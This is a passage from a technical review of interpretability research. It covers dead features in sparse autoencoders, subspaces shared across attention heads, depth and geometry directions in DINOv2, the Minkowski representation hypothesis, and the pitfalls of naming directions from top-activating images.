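Large dictionaries often contain many dead features, which never activate. Wang and colleagues count a feature as dead if it doesn't activate once in 10 million tokens. In dictionaries of a million features for the attention outputs of Llama-3.1 8B, standard training left 87% dead. Across that model's layers, they found more dead features where the activations had a lower effective dimension, as attention outputs do. Their explanation is that a dictionary usually starts from random directions, which fit poorly with the narrower space that the outputs occupy. Their remedy is to start it inside that space:

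1. Collect the layer's outputs on many tokens and compute their singular value decomposition.
2. Keep the leading singular vectors as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Choose random directions for the dictionary, as the rows of a matrix W, and project them onto the subspace by replacing W with W V Vᵀ.
4. Use the same directions for the encoder, and train as usual.

The method uses the singular vectors only to define a subspace. Rotating the vectors within that subspace leaves V Vᵀ unchanged, so the dictionary would start from the same directions. This is how singular vectors should be used if concepts lie inside the subspace but not along its axes.

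With 32,768 features, this starting point almost eliminated dead features. With a million, it left more of them than the usual remedy, an extra training penalty for dead features, but reconstructed the outputs better. Reducing the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% also required SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates only the features that receive a training signal at each step.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether low dimension causes dead features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a different explanation. In identical autoencoders, almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The paper attributes this to a few dimensions with extreme values, which move the average activation far from zero. Features that point away from this average start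 with negative inputs, so they never activate or learn. If this is the main cause, subtracting the average might help more than choosing a subspace.

It's also uncertain how closely the starting subspace matches the one that heads share. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Wang and colleagues attribute the low dimension of attention outputs to overlap between the heads' output subspaces, an explanation they had earlier offered only as an intuition. But a few heads with highly variable outputs could also produce the leading singular vectors of a layer's outputs.

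### Whole subspaces as units of meaning

Another option is to name small subspaces instead of directions. For example, a subspace could stand for "colour", and the positions inside it for particular colours. This suits concepts that exclude each other, because they can overlap within one subspace without causing much interference.

Huang and Hahn look for such subspaces without labels. They rotate the activations and divide the new coordinates into blocks. Within each block, they measure the distance from every activation to its nearest neighbour and adjust the rotation to make these distances small. They merge blocks that still contain much of the same information.

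Suppose every patch has one colour and one texture. In a block that contains only colour, all red patches lie along the same line, whatever their texture, so each has close neighbours. A block that mixes colour and texture has a separate region for each combination, so the patches are further apart.

In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn tested the blocks by changing one piece of information in a text, such as which word came before the current one. They replaced the contents of one block at a time and measured how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few blocks (higher is better). Averaged over five tests, their blocks scored 0.71. The best alternative scored 0.56, two versions based on principal components scored 0.38 and 0.32, and random blocks scored 0.21. The results are for the residual stream of a language model, not a subspace that heads share.

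Some of the evidence from CLIP fits this view. In the last-layer head that Gentile and colleagues associate with colours, the overall theme is clearer than the names of the individual axes, as we would expect if the whole subspace represented colour. But the theory requires colours to exclude each other more than they do in images. Although a small patch may have one main colour, the class token summarises the whole image, which often has several.

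### Dictionaries in vision models

The published dictionaries for vision transformers appear to use the activations of whole layers, not the joined outputs of heads. They therefore show whether dictionaries work for visual concepts in general, but don't directly test the concepts in a shared subspace.

In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for CLIP and DINO. In a small CLIP model whose activations have 768 dimensions, more than 500 features were active per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 small. If 500 other features were equally active in random directions, they would change a reading of one feature by about 0.8, almost as much as the feature's own contribution of 1. Real features don't have random directions and aren't equally active, but having more than 500 active per patch is far from the sparse case in which superposition works well.

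Joseph and colleagues suggest several explanations. Images may contain more information than text, and this model divides an image into only about 50 patches, whereas GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens. The training methods also come from work on language. When they limited the number of active features to 64 or 128, some features were still polysemantic.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, compared a dictionary with principal components, using the final class token of a CLIP ViT-L/14. They labelled each direction by matching its top-activating images to a list of class names. The dictionary's features received 5,363 different labels, and the principal components received fewer than 500.

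This comparison favours the dictionary because it has far more directions. It contained 30,000 features, of which 17,455 activated often enough to analyse, while a space of 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 principal components. If the labels come from those 17,455 features, the dictionary had about one new label for every three features, whereas the principal components could have had almost one for every two. Most of the features also had top-activating images that looked unexpectedly dissimilar, so many of the labels may mean little.

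### Weaknesses of dictionaries

A singular value decomposition returns the same axes every time, apart from their signs and any ties between singular values. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Dead features make this worse. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that, in the cases with extreme activation values, the random starting point determines whether most features survive. Dictionary size may also matter, because a larger dictionary has room to split "red" into "red clothing" and "red vehicles". Researchers could train several dictionaries and keep only the features that reappear, because a feature that appears in only one run is weak evidence of a concept that the network itself uses.

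Features can also fail to activate where their names suggest they should. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature in a two-layer language model that predicts "board" when the word has appeared earlier in a similar context. In a million tokens, they found 68 places that fit this description where the feature didn't activate. They checked each one and concluded that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction there, often because the text suggested another word more strongly. This is a reasonable defence, but it also shows that the original description was too broad. The 68 exceptions are few only if the pattern occurs much more often than that in the million tokens.

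Sparse training may even encourage such gaps. If a dictionary has a feature for fire engines, activating it alone incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating "red" as well. Someone who relied on the "red" feature would then miss red fire engines.

It also isn't clear that dictionary features are easier to name than singular axes. Even if they are easier to name than neurons or heads, singular axes may be too. A fair comparison would start with one shared subspace and name the same number of directions from each of its singular axes, a sparse rotation of those axes, and a larger dictionary. If the rotation did as well as the dictionary and better than the singular axes, the problem would be the angle of the axes. If only the dictionary did better, the problem would be that there are too few of them.

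## The view that much of what heads share has no name

An axis can be strong, common to many heads and important to the network without matching any word. Heads need information about a patch's position as well as its content, and they may also use quantities that captions rarely mention, such as distance from the camera. If much of what heads share is of this kind, rotating the axes or learning a larger dictionary will match only some of it to concepts people can name. The evidence comes from single heads and whole layers of vision transformers, mostly DINOv2, and not from a subspace fitted to many heads at once.

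### Mean, position and content

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* divides the vector of each patch into three parts:

f_p(x) = m + s_p + c_p(x)

Here m is the average over all images and positions in a layer, s_p is the average at position p minus m, and c_p(x) is what remains for image x at that position. Suppose one coordinate is 6 for the top patch and 1 for the bottom patch of one image, and 8 and 5 for the same patches of a second image. The overall average is 5. Top patches average 7, so their position effect is +2, and bottom patches average 3, so theirs is −2. The first image's top patch has the value 6 = 5 + 2 − 1, so its content residual is −1.

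The mean m, which is the same for every patch, is the clearest example of a component that can be strong but has no name. If we measure m after layer normalisation, it makes a head add the same vector, m W_VO, to every token of every image, because attention weights sum to one. In the query-key matrix, the m of the attended tokens adds the same amount to every score in a row, which softmax cancels. A decomposition of weights alone uses no images, so it can't subtract m and may return a strong axis that mostly picks up this constant.

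In every layer of DINOv2, the position effects form a smooth, nearly flat sheet on which neighbouring patches stay next to each other. In a supervised model, the sheet collapses almost to a line by the fifth layer. People could name an axis that runs from left to right across the sheet, but some patterns that heads use look like waves across the image and have no everyday name.

The three parts don't match their labels exactly. Photographs usually have sky at the top, so the position effect of the top patches includes some of the average sky. The content residual contains everything that changes from image to image, including colours and textures but also exposure, noise and mixtures of edges that have no name.

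The paper checks the separation by training linear classifiers to predict a patch's position. Classifiers given the whole vector were almost perfect in early layers and about 20% accurate in the last ones. Those given only the content residual did no better than chance. The subtraction guarantees this, because it gives every position the same average residual, and the best linear classifier then ignores its input. Position could still affect the residual in other ways, for example if content varies more in the middle of the image than at the edges.

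### What query-key modes respond to

The paper next applies this split to the query-key singular modes described earlier, each of which adds σ_n (x_i · u_n)(v_n · x_j) to the attention score between two tokens. Replacing each token with its three parts gives nine products. The paper squares each product and sums the squares over token pairs to get that product's energy. It then averages the energies of products that differ only in order, such as content–position and position–content, which leaves six kinds of interaction.

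It applies this to two models, a supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-B/14, each with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Content–content interactions had the largest share of the energy, followed by content–position and then purely positional interactions. The first two together accounted for most of the energy, particularly in deeper layers. In every layer, the content–position share was larger in DINOv2 than in the supervised model.

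This counts against the most extreme version of the view, in which heads mainly share information about position or a constant. It doesn't show that what the heads share has a name, because the content residual includes much more than the properties people can name. Content–position modes may also be hard to name even when their content is familiar. For example, a mode could make patches near the top of an image attend to anything that looks like an ear, so only one of its two vectors would match a visual concept.

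In the supervised model, a few leading modes held most of each head's interaction energy, while in DINOv2 the energy was spread over many modes. The weaker modes' share of DINOv2's content interactions also grew in deeper layers. A low-dimensional subspace built from only the strongest directions could therefore leave out much of the content.

The paper also reports that most modes specialise in content, position or the mean. In its plots, modes cluster near the corners of a triangle, with one corner for each category. However, the method first divides each mode's energy by the head's total for the same kind of interaction, which can exaggerate specialisation. Suppose a head has 100 units of content–content energy and 2 of position–position energy, and one mode has 5 units of content–content energy and 1 of position–position energy. The mode has 5% of the head's content energy and 50% of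 its position energy, so it would appear near the position corner, although five-sixths of its own energy concerns content.

These results describe each head separately and cover only the query-key side, so they don't show whether different heads use the same positional directions or what heads write to the residual stream.

### Directions that carry depth

In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that carry scene geometry. They compared DINOv2 with a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden patches, and with iBOT, which combines the two approaches. All three were large models with 24 layers.

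The researchers kept each model frozen and trained a linear probe, a single matrix W that takes a patch's vectors from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 (4,096 numbers in total) and predicts which of 256 depth ranges the patch falls in. They then took the singular value decomposition of W, not of any attention head. They projected the vectors onto the k leading reading directions, ran the same probe on the result without retraining it, and measured how often the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

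| Model | Linear probe | Larger decoder that combines patches |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| iBOT | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 60.3% | 70.2% |

For MAE, 32 directions were enough to recover over 98% of the linear probe's accuracy. DINOv2 needed at least 64, although with eight its predictions already showed a coherent layout of the room. Accuracy fell below 18% when Zhou and colleagues removed the leading directions and kept the rest, and also when they kept only the same number of random directions.

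The two controls are weaker than they look. A random 64-dimensional subspace keeps on average only 1.6% of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional vector, so a frozen probe would fail on it almost regardless of where the model stores depth. Removing the leading directions takes away what this probe relies on most, but a new probe trained on what was left might still find depth there. The experiment shows that a few dozen directions are *sufficient* to read out depth, but not that the rest of the stream contains no depth information. It also doesn't show that the model uses these directions, because the researchers measured the probe's predictions, not the model's output.

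The subspace as a whole can be named "depth", but its individual axes may have no names. For instance, the first might separate near from far, and the second might separate middle distances from both extremes. The second axis would be useful for predicting depth, but few people would recognise it as a visual property. If the axes are like this, the result is at least as consistent with the idea of naming whole subspaces as with the view that there is nothing to name.

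Three probes trained from different random starting points found similar subspaces when the researchers kept up to 16 directions (similarity was above 0.93 for DINOv2). With 64 or more, the similarity was low. Some of the directions DINOv2 needs for full accuracy therefore depend on the probe's random starting point, so naming them individually would make little sense.

Geometry is also strongest in different layers from those that most naming studies examine. In DINOv2, layers 12 and 18 accounted for over 72% of the squared weight in the probe, and layer 24 for about 10%. This measure depends partly on the size of each layer's activations, but separate probes for each layer support the same conclusion. Their accuracy peaked at layer 18 for surface orientation, layer 21 for depth, and layer 24 for labelling the objects in a scene. Decomposing only the last few layers could therefore make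 shared axes look easier to name than they are across the whole network.

We don't yet know whether many heads read the depth subspace, but we could measure it. In a stream of 1,024 dimensions, a 16-dimensional depth subspace would overlap a random head's 64-dimensional reading subspace by one dimension on average. A much larger overlap across many heads would mean that depth is part of what they share.

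### Concepts as regions

The depth results still rest on the assumption that directions carry information. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They started with its usual form, the linear representation hypothesis, in which features are in superposition as nearly perpendicular directions, with only a few active for any one token. To apply this hypothesis to DINOv2-B, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, eight of which are active per token.

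Several observations didn't fit the hypothesis well:

- Some features had much more similar directions than random vectors would have. With an optimised arrangement of 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, Fel and colleagues kept every cosine below 0.066, but their dictionary contained small, tight clusters.
- The singular values of the dictionary fell sharply, so its features don't use all parts of the space equally.
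- Three features, which represent position, were active almost everywhere at low strength.
- The patches of a single image formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, with gradual transitions between objects. Removing the directions that encode position hardly changed this.

The clusters may come partly from the training method, which makes every feature a weighted average of real activations. If the activations form clusters, the features can too. Random averages of activations would be a fairer baseline than random vectors.

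Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which describes a token as a sum of convex mixtures. A convex mixture is an average whose weights are never negative and add up to one, so the mixtures of three points fill the triangle between them. The points being mixed are called archetypes. A patch of rabbit fur, for example, might be the sum of a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colours that is mostly brown, and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy. The possible mixtures of each kind form a region, and the set of all sums that take one point from each region is the Minkowski sum of the regions.

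Attention produces sums of this form. In the notation used earlier, head h adds to token i the vector

Σ_j A_h,ij (x_j W_VO,h)

Each head's output is a convex combination of the vectors x_j W_VO,h, one for each token in the image, because the attention weights are positive and sum to one. The output therefore lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls.

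This argument is correct, but it doesn't prove the full hypothesis. The points a head mixes come from the tokens of the current image, so they change with every image, whereas "rabbit" and "brown" are meant to be fixed archetypes. Under the hypothesis, only a few of the regions contribute to each token, but in attention every head adds something, although a head's contribution can be small if it attends to tokens for which x_j W_VO,h is close to zero. The argument also doesn't cover the outputs of the MLPs, which are part of the stream too.

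If the hypothesis is right, "rabbit" is an archetype and the region around it, and a token is a rabbit to the extent that it lies close to that archetype. A direction, by contrast, has no end. Suppose "plain" is at 0 on a line and "striped" is at 1. A token at 0.5 is faintly striped, but one at 3 is not three times as striped, because no mixture of the two archetypes reaches that point. Fel and colleagues suggest this may be why pushing activations further along a direction eventually stops having the desired effect.

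If the hypothesis is right, a shared axis could also have an end that is easy to name without measuring a single concept. In a sum of regions, the highest possible score on any axis belongs to a combination of archetypes, one from each region. Even a random axis could therefore have a brown, fluffy rabbit at one end. But "brown, fluffy rabbit" would be a poor description of the tokens with middling scores, which could combine animals, colours and textures in many different ways.

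### Testing the hypothesis

Fel and colleagues call this view a working hypothesis and their evidence preliminary. The results of each of their three tests on ImageNet images have another possible explanation.

The first test compared two kinds of path between pairs of tokens. Straight lines moved away from the activations that occur in real images, while paths that stepped between neighbouring tokens stayed close to them. The second kind would almost certainly stay close, because its steps are between real tokens. The straight-line result poses a difficulty for the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and so contains the whole line between any two of its points. Fel and colleagues interpret the result as movement along the faces of the regions, which requires also assuming that real tokens occupy only part of the space the hypothesis allows.

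In the second test, about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did. But the archetypes were fitted to each image separately, whereas the autoencoder has one dictionary for all images. Mixtures of ten points also lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, so principal component analysis with nine components would reconstruct the same image at least as well. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the tokens of one image are low-dimensional than that they are convex mixtures. It also used a single region per image, so it didn't test whether several regions add together.

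The hypothesis predicts groups of archetypes that tend to be active together. In the third test, the researchers found clear groups of this kind, but they found little evidence of them in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

There is also a mathematical obstacle to finding the regions. A regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions, but it is also the sum of three line segments. It is impossible to tell from the hexagon alone whether the network combines two choices, each among three archetypes, or three scales, each with two ends. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general and suggest using attention weights and the outputs of separate heads to resolve it. If they are right, a method that keeps only the heads' shared subspace discards information needed to name its contents.

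### What a defender of directions can answer

A defender could start with the same dictionary. With only eight active features per token, it accounted for over 88% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, and most pairs of features were nearly perpendicular. Some features point in almost exactly opposite directions and have opposite meanings, such as a white shirt and a black shirt, as one would expect of an axis with two nameable ends. The clusters are also less of a problem if directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular, since there is no reason to expect that of related concepts like "red" and "orange".

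Regions don't necessarily rule out directions either. Take the earlier example in which unit vectors for red, green and blue lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and treat them as archetypes. If a token x is a mixture of the three, the weight of red is

1/3 + (2/3)(x · r)

where r is the vector for red. The formula gives 1 at red and 0 at green and blue. A dot product with one direction therefore still measures how red the token is, and the only difference is that the result can't go above 1. This works whenever the archetypes are the corners of a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. With four archetypes at the corners of a square, the same token can have several sets of weights, and no direction can settle which is correct.

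It's also difficult to show that something has no name. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found features that respond to patches everywhere except on a particular object, but only if the object is in the image. No single word describes this, but the phrase "not the rabbit, but there is a rabbit" does. Hundreds of other features were active only on register tokens, extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch. Several of these responded to motion blur, lighting or the bright patterns that light makes through water. A photographer could name all of these effects, though few captions would mention them. The features most useful for estimating depth fell into three families, related to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. Some features that seem nameless may have names that are just missing from the list of phrases a method uses.

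Finally, researchers can remove the mean and position effects before they look for shared axes. CLIP's class token has no position in the image, so subtracting its average over images is enough. The token can still carry information about where objects are, as in "a person on the left", but that counts as content. For patches, researchers would subtract a separate average at each position. Position and content effects are uncorrelated by construction, so their variances along any axis add up, and researchers could report how much of each shared axis's variance comes from position. If that share were large for the leading axes, much of what the heads have in common would be about position, even if the axes happened to match words.

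## What the most activating images can and cannot show

People usually start naming a direction by looking at the images that score highest on it. This method needs no text network, so it works for DINOv2 as well as CLIP, and researchers could apply it unchanged to the axes of a shared subspace. But the highest-scoring images are a small and unusual part of what an axis responds to, so a name that fits them may fit few of the others.

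### From an axis to a name

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a collection of images, such as the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.
2. Run the network on every image and project the class token, or each patch, onto the axis.
3. Rank the projections. For patches, keep only the best patch of each image, so that one photograph can't fill the list.
4. View the images at both the positive and the negative end.
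5. Propose a name for each end, or for the contrast between them.
6. Test the names on images that nobody looked at while proposing them.

A singular vector has a positive end and a negative end. The fourth step is easy to forget for people used to sparse autoencoders, whose features usually can't go below zero and so have only the positive end.

Projecting the summed outputs of a group of heads onto an axis of a shared subspace measures what those heads write along it. Projecting the whole residual stream would mix in what the MLPs and other heads have written. The ranking of images also depends on whether one divides each projection by the length of the vector. Without the division, images with unusually long vectors can rank at the top on many different axes.

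The viewer also needs to know where in the image to look. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a feature in the first layer of a supervised vision transformer that responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside one patch. This would be hard to guess from whole photographs, so the paper shows the highest-scoring patches and the image's class next to each image. It states that this makes features significantly easier to interpret, but gives no figure for the improvement. Showing the patches seems clearly helpful. The class label is more doubtful, because reading "zebra" under six images suggests a name for the feature before the viewer has looked for one.

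### Sixteen images out of five thousand

Suppose an axis gives equal weight to two concepts with perpendicular directions, "printed text" and "fur", and no image in the collection contains both. If text has a maximum strength of 5 and fur a maximum of 3, the highest projections onto the axis are 5/√2 = 3.54 for text and 3/√2 = 2.12 for fur. All the top images show text, so a viewer would name the axis "text".

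Now suppose that 5,000 images have a sizeable projection onto the axis. Of these, 2,000 contain text, at strengths spread evenly from 1 to 5, and 3,000 contain fur, at strengths spread evenly from 1 to 3. The top 16 images are 0.32% of the total. Half of the text images have a strength above 3, so the first image with fur appears at about rank 1,001. A viewer would have to look through a fifth of the images before seeing any fur, although three-fifths of the 5,000 contain it.

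Sampling from the whole range is a better remedy than viewing more top images. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a study of language models, tests descriptions this way. For each feature, it divides the range from zero to a maximum into four bands of equal width and draws five examples from each. If a band has too few examples, the study adds some from the top of the ranking but leaves them out of the per-band results. For the invented axis, about 10 of the 20 examples would show fur, and the name "text" would be wrong for all 10.

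A failure in the lowest band is weaker evidence against a name than a failure in the middle, because other concepts in the image can produce a weak projection in a small subspace by interference alone. Results for each band are therefore more informative than one average.

### Dependence on the collection

ImageNet's validation set has an average of 50 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes. If its zebras have the strongest stripes, the top 16 images for a "striped" axis could all be zebras. A viewer could not tell from those images whether the axis represents "striped", "zebra" or "dry grassland". A second collection with striped shirts, awnings and flags would show whether the axis responds to stripes in general.

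The best-known evidence for this problem comes from a language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) took sentence vectors from the last layer of BERT and ranked sentences from four text collections along single coordinates. One coordinate was confidently described in three incompatible ways, each based on a different collection. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four collections.

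The collection also determines which directions researchers can evaluate. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that the number of a language model's features available for scoring varies with the text collection, which introduces a small selection bias. It also draws five random sets of ten examples from each feature's top 100 and has a model write a new explanation for each set. This check takes little work, and researchers could use it for images too. If five draws from a direction's top 100 images lead to five different names, none of the names deserves much trust.

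Basile and colleagues found that a late head's principal components change from one collection to another. This is a separate problem, because an axis computed from weights stays fixed even if the name people give it changes.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that a search through a dataset can miss informative images, and that generating images by optimisation instead can produce "fooling" inputs, which strongly activate a unit without looking like any natural image. For vision transformers, the residual replacement paper describes generated images as harder to interpret than real ones. It seems safer to name a unit using one collection of photographs and test the name on another.

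### One direction with several concepts

Top-activating images can reveal that a direction is polysemantic, but only if its concepts activate it about equally strongly. Bu and Gandelsman give an example involving attention heads in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025). They study a version of CLIP that uses a convolutional network instead of a vision transformer, with attention heads in the last layer to combine the parts of the image. They split the image representation into contributions, each from one neuron in the last convolutional layer paired with one attention head.

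They report that a single direction is enough to describe each neuron-head pair's contribution. Replacing the pairs' contributions with one-dimensional versions left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while doing the same to whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. The result for pairs follows from their formula, in which a neuron's contribution through a head is one fixed row of the head's value-output matrix multiplied by a number, so it always lies along that row.

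The top images for neuron 624 show butterflies, and those for its pair with head 21 show butterflies on clothing. The head's own top images look quite different. Bu and Gandelsman picked this pair because its direction was the closest of all the pairs to the word "butterfly", but they cite its sixth image as evidence that even this pair is polysemantic. Their text-based description of the pair lists "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", but not clothing. The top images and the text description therefore support different names for the same direction.

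They also measure how tightly each unit's top ten images cluster in an embedding space, and treat tighter clustering as a sign that the unit has fewer meanings. The invented axis for text and fur would score well, since its top ten images all show text. Clustering images sampled from the whole range would be a fairer check, and a viewer could then name each cluster.

Each pair belongs to one head, so these results don't show that heads share an axis. But one neuron's rows are easy to compare across heads. If the rows for neuron 624 were nearly parallel in many heads, those heads would be writing information about butterflies along a common direction.

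### Readiness to find a theme

People who expect to find a pattern usually find one, particularly if someone suggests it first. In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed automatic explanations of a language model's features. One expert could not identify a concept for a feature and borrowed a suggestion, "careful examination of records". After rechecking the examples, the expert found several mismatches and marked the explanation for revision. Reading the suggestions before the examples also influenced another expert's judgements. Viewers can reduce this influence by writing down their own description before they see anyone else's.

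Showing low-scoring images alongside the top ones also helps. If both sets are outdoor photographs, "outdoors" can't be the right name for the axis. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) includes a prompt for an automatic labeller to identify the property that consistently separates the top images from the bottom ones.

Contrast between high- and low-scoring images can also make people seem to understand a unit better than they do. In a test that Borowski and colleagues introduced and Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) extended to nine vision models, participants see the highest- and lowest-scoring images for a unit, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test but replaced the highest-scoring images with ones from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000.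 These images contain almost no information about the unit, so participants should have been right half the time.

They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Apparently they could often reject the image that looked more like the low-scoring ones, without knowing what the unit responded to. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported a higher score for ResNet-50 (83%) than for ViT-B/32 (80%), but ViT-B/32 scored further above its new baseline, by 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

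### Properties missing from the word list

Automatic labellers often choose from a fixed list of labels, and the closest one may still be wrong. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in the MLPs of four vision transformers. This method records each neuron's activations on 113,305 images and uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image. It then labels the neuron with the word that best fits the images that activate it most, with a penalty for words that fit images in general.

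Colour labels dominated the first layer, where 19 neurons in the supervised model were labelled "green". Labels for objects and living things became more common in later layers. But some labels, such as "fujifilm", "slashdot" and "aaa", are not visual properties. Dorszewski and colleagues cite an earlier user study of the same method, in which about 55–80% of the labels fitted and 20–30% of the neurons had no simple label.

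To remove poor labels, they kept only neurons that scored above their layer's average. This left about 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each layer. The rule makes layers easier to compare, but it can't show that a whole layer's neurons are hard to name. It would also keep a good share of random directions, because some of them must score above their own average.

A fixed cutoff is better in this respect. SemanticLens, a labelling method by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), gives a component no label if the best match falls below a threshold. It represents a component by the average CLIP-style embedding of its top images. On ImageNet, about 30 images were enough for a stable average. Averaging removes background details, but it can also hide a mixture. If half the images show pianos and half show snow, the average lies between the two, and the closest label might describe neither.

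Researchers can also look for important features that their list of labels doesn't cover. In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues estimate how much each dictionary feature in CLIP contributes to an output, then pick out those that contribute a lot but match none of the expected labels well. Across several CLIP models, they found hundreds of surprising features. Many involved words with two meanings, compound nouns, text in images, or quirks of a dataset. A person could describe some of these easily, so a poor match to the list doesn't prove that a feature has no name.

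People run into a similar limit when they write descriptions themselves. The residual replacement paper reports features for the narrow space between two objects and for vanishing points, and notes that top-activating images often make a pattern clearer than a short description can. Viewers who are asked to describe an axis in their own words should therefore have a "no name" option. A viewer who chooses it can still try to pick out new images that belong with the ones already shown. If the viewer succeeds, the axis has a recognisable meaning but no word for it, so it does not meet the definition of a concept used here.

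### Random directions as a control

None of the remedies so far would show whether an axis is better than an arbitrary direction. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random combinations of units in image classifiers seemed as meaningful as those for single units. But in *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues compared the units of convolutional networks with image regions that people had labelled, and found that fewer units matched a concept after a random rotation of a layer's axes. Both results can be true, because a direction can have coherent top images without responding to one concept wherever it occurs.

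Bolukbasi and colleagues included the same control in their study of BERT. According to the summary in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, annotators found patterns in 80% of the sets of top sentences for 25 coordinates, 82% of those for 33 random directions, and only 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Since the annotators found patterns in so few of the randomly chosen sets, the top sentences for random directions really did have something in common.

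A small calculation suggests why. In a 64-dimensional subspace with 64 perpendicular concept directions, a random direction gives some weight to every concept, and the largest positive weight is typically about 0.3. The concept with that weight accounts for only about 9% of the direction's squared length. But if each image contains just one concept, at a strength of up to 1, the images that contain this concept at full strength still score highest and fill the top of the ranking. A viewer would see a coherent set of images and miss the concepts that make up the other 91%.

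Recent studies often use a different control, comparing one kind of unit with another. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has a vision-language model judge whether a neuron's top 20 images share one visual feature. It compares neurons that recur across several models with 100 other neurons chosen at random from each model. The residual replacement paper compares dictionary features with neurons. These comparisons can show whether one kind of unit is easier to interpret, but neither includes random directions, so they can't show how many of the apparent meanings would be found for any direction.

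Automatic scores need the control too. According to the same summary, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders with versions containing frozen random components, and the two scored nearly the same on several measures.

The randomly rotated axes suggested earlier test the choice of axes within the shared subspace. Random directions from the whole residual stream would also be useful, because they would show whether directions in the shared subspace are easier to name than those in the rest of the stream.

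### What people see in vision transformer features

The residual replacement paper includes one of the largest sets of human annotations for vision transformers, covering a supervised model, CLIP and DINOv2. The annotated directions come from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, not from attention heads.

The researchers rated 640 visualisations per layer without knowing which came from dictionary features and which from raw neurons. They marked whether each was interpretable with "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) and added a short explanation. Sixteen students without special knowledge of the field repeated the exercise, spending about two hours each. Both groups rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

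The researchers separately annotated 200 features per layer, 6,600 in all, and cross-checked the interpretations. They sorted the features into categories such as colour, texture, object, position, polysemantic and uninterpretable. In all three models, features in the early layers mostly represented simple properties, while those in the later layers mostly represented objects or other high-level concepts. For example, one feature in the sixth layer of the supervised model responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

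Ratings were generally lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. If this also holds for the subspaces that heads share, the axes of a subspace fitted to the middle layers would be harder to name than those of one fitted to the last few. The features for vanishing points and for spaces between objects came from the middle layers, which fits the evidence that vision transformers represent much of a scene's geometry before the final layer.

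The ratings measure whether people *think* they understand a feature. Colin and colleagues tested whether people actually understand it, using sparse autoencoder features from the last layer or the one before it in six vision transformers. Participants saw a generated image, nine strongly activating photographs and maps of where the feature was active. In one task, they then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 13,400 responses from 377 people remained after quality checks.

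| Model | Location score (chance = 50) | Fit of description to images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP (similar to CLIP) | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

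DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but the lowest scores for location and agreement. High ratings are therefore weak evidence when a study has no test on new images. The four models that learned without a fixed list of labels, including CLIP, also did worse than the supervised model of the same size. Learning from captions, as CLIP does, evidently doesn't guarantee features that people find easy to describe.

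Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas did best on all three measures of understanding. The location task may partly explain this result. Its chance level corresponds to the average activation in the image, so someone who always clicked on the main object could beat chance without understanding the feature. Testing random directions would show by how much. In the description task, Colin and colleagues compared each description with the same nine photographs the participant had based it on, so a high score shows that the description fits the top images but not whether it applies to new ones.

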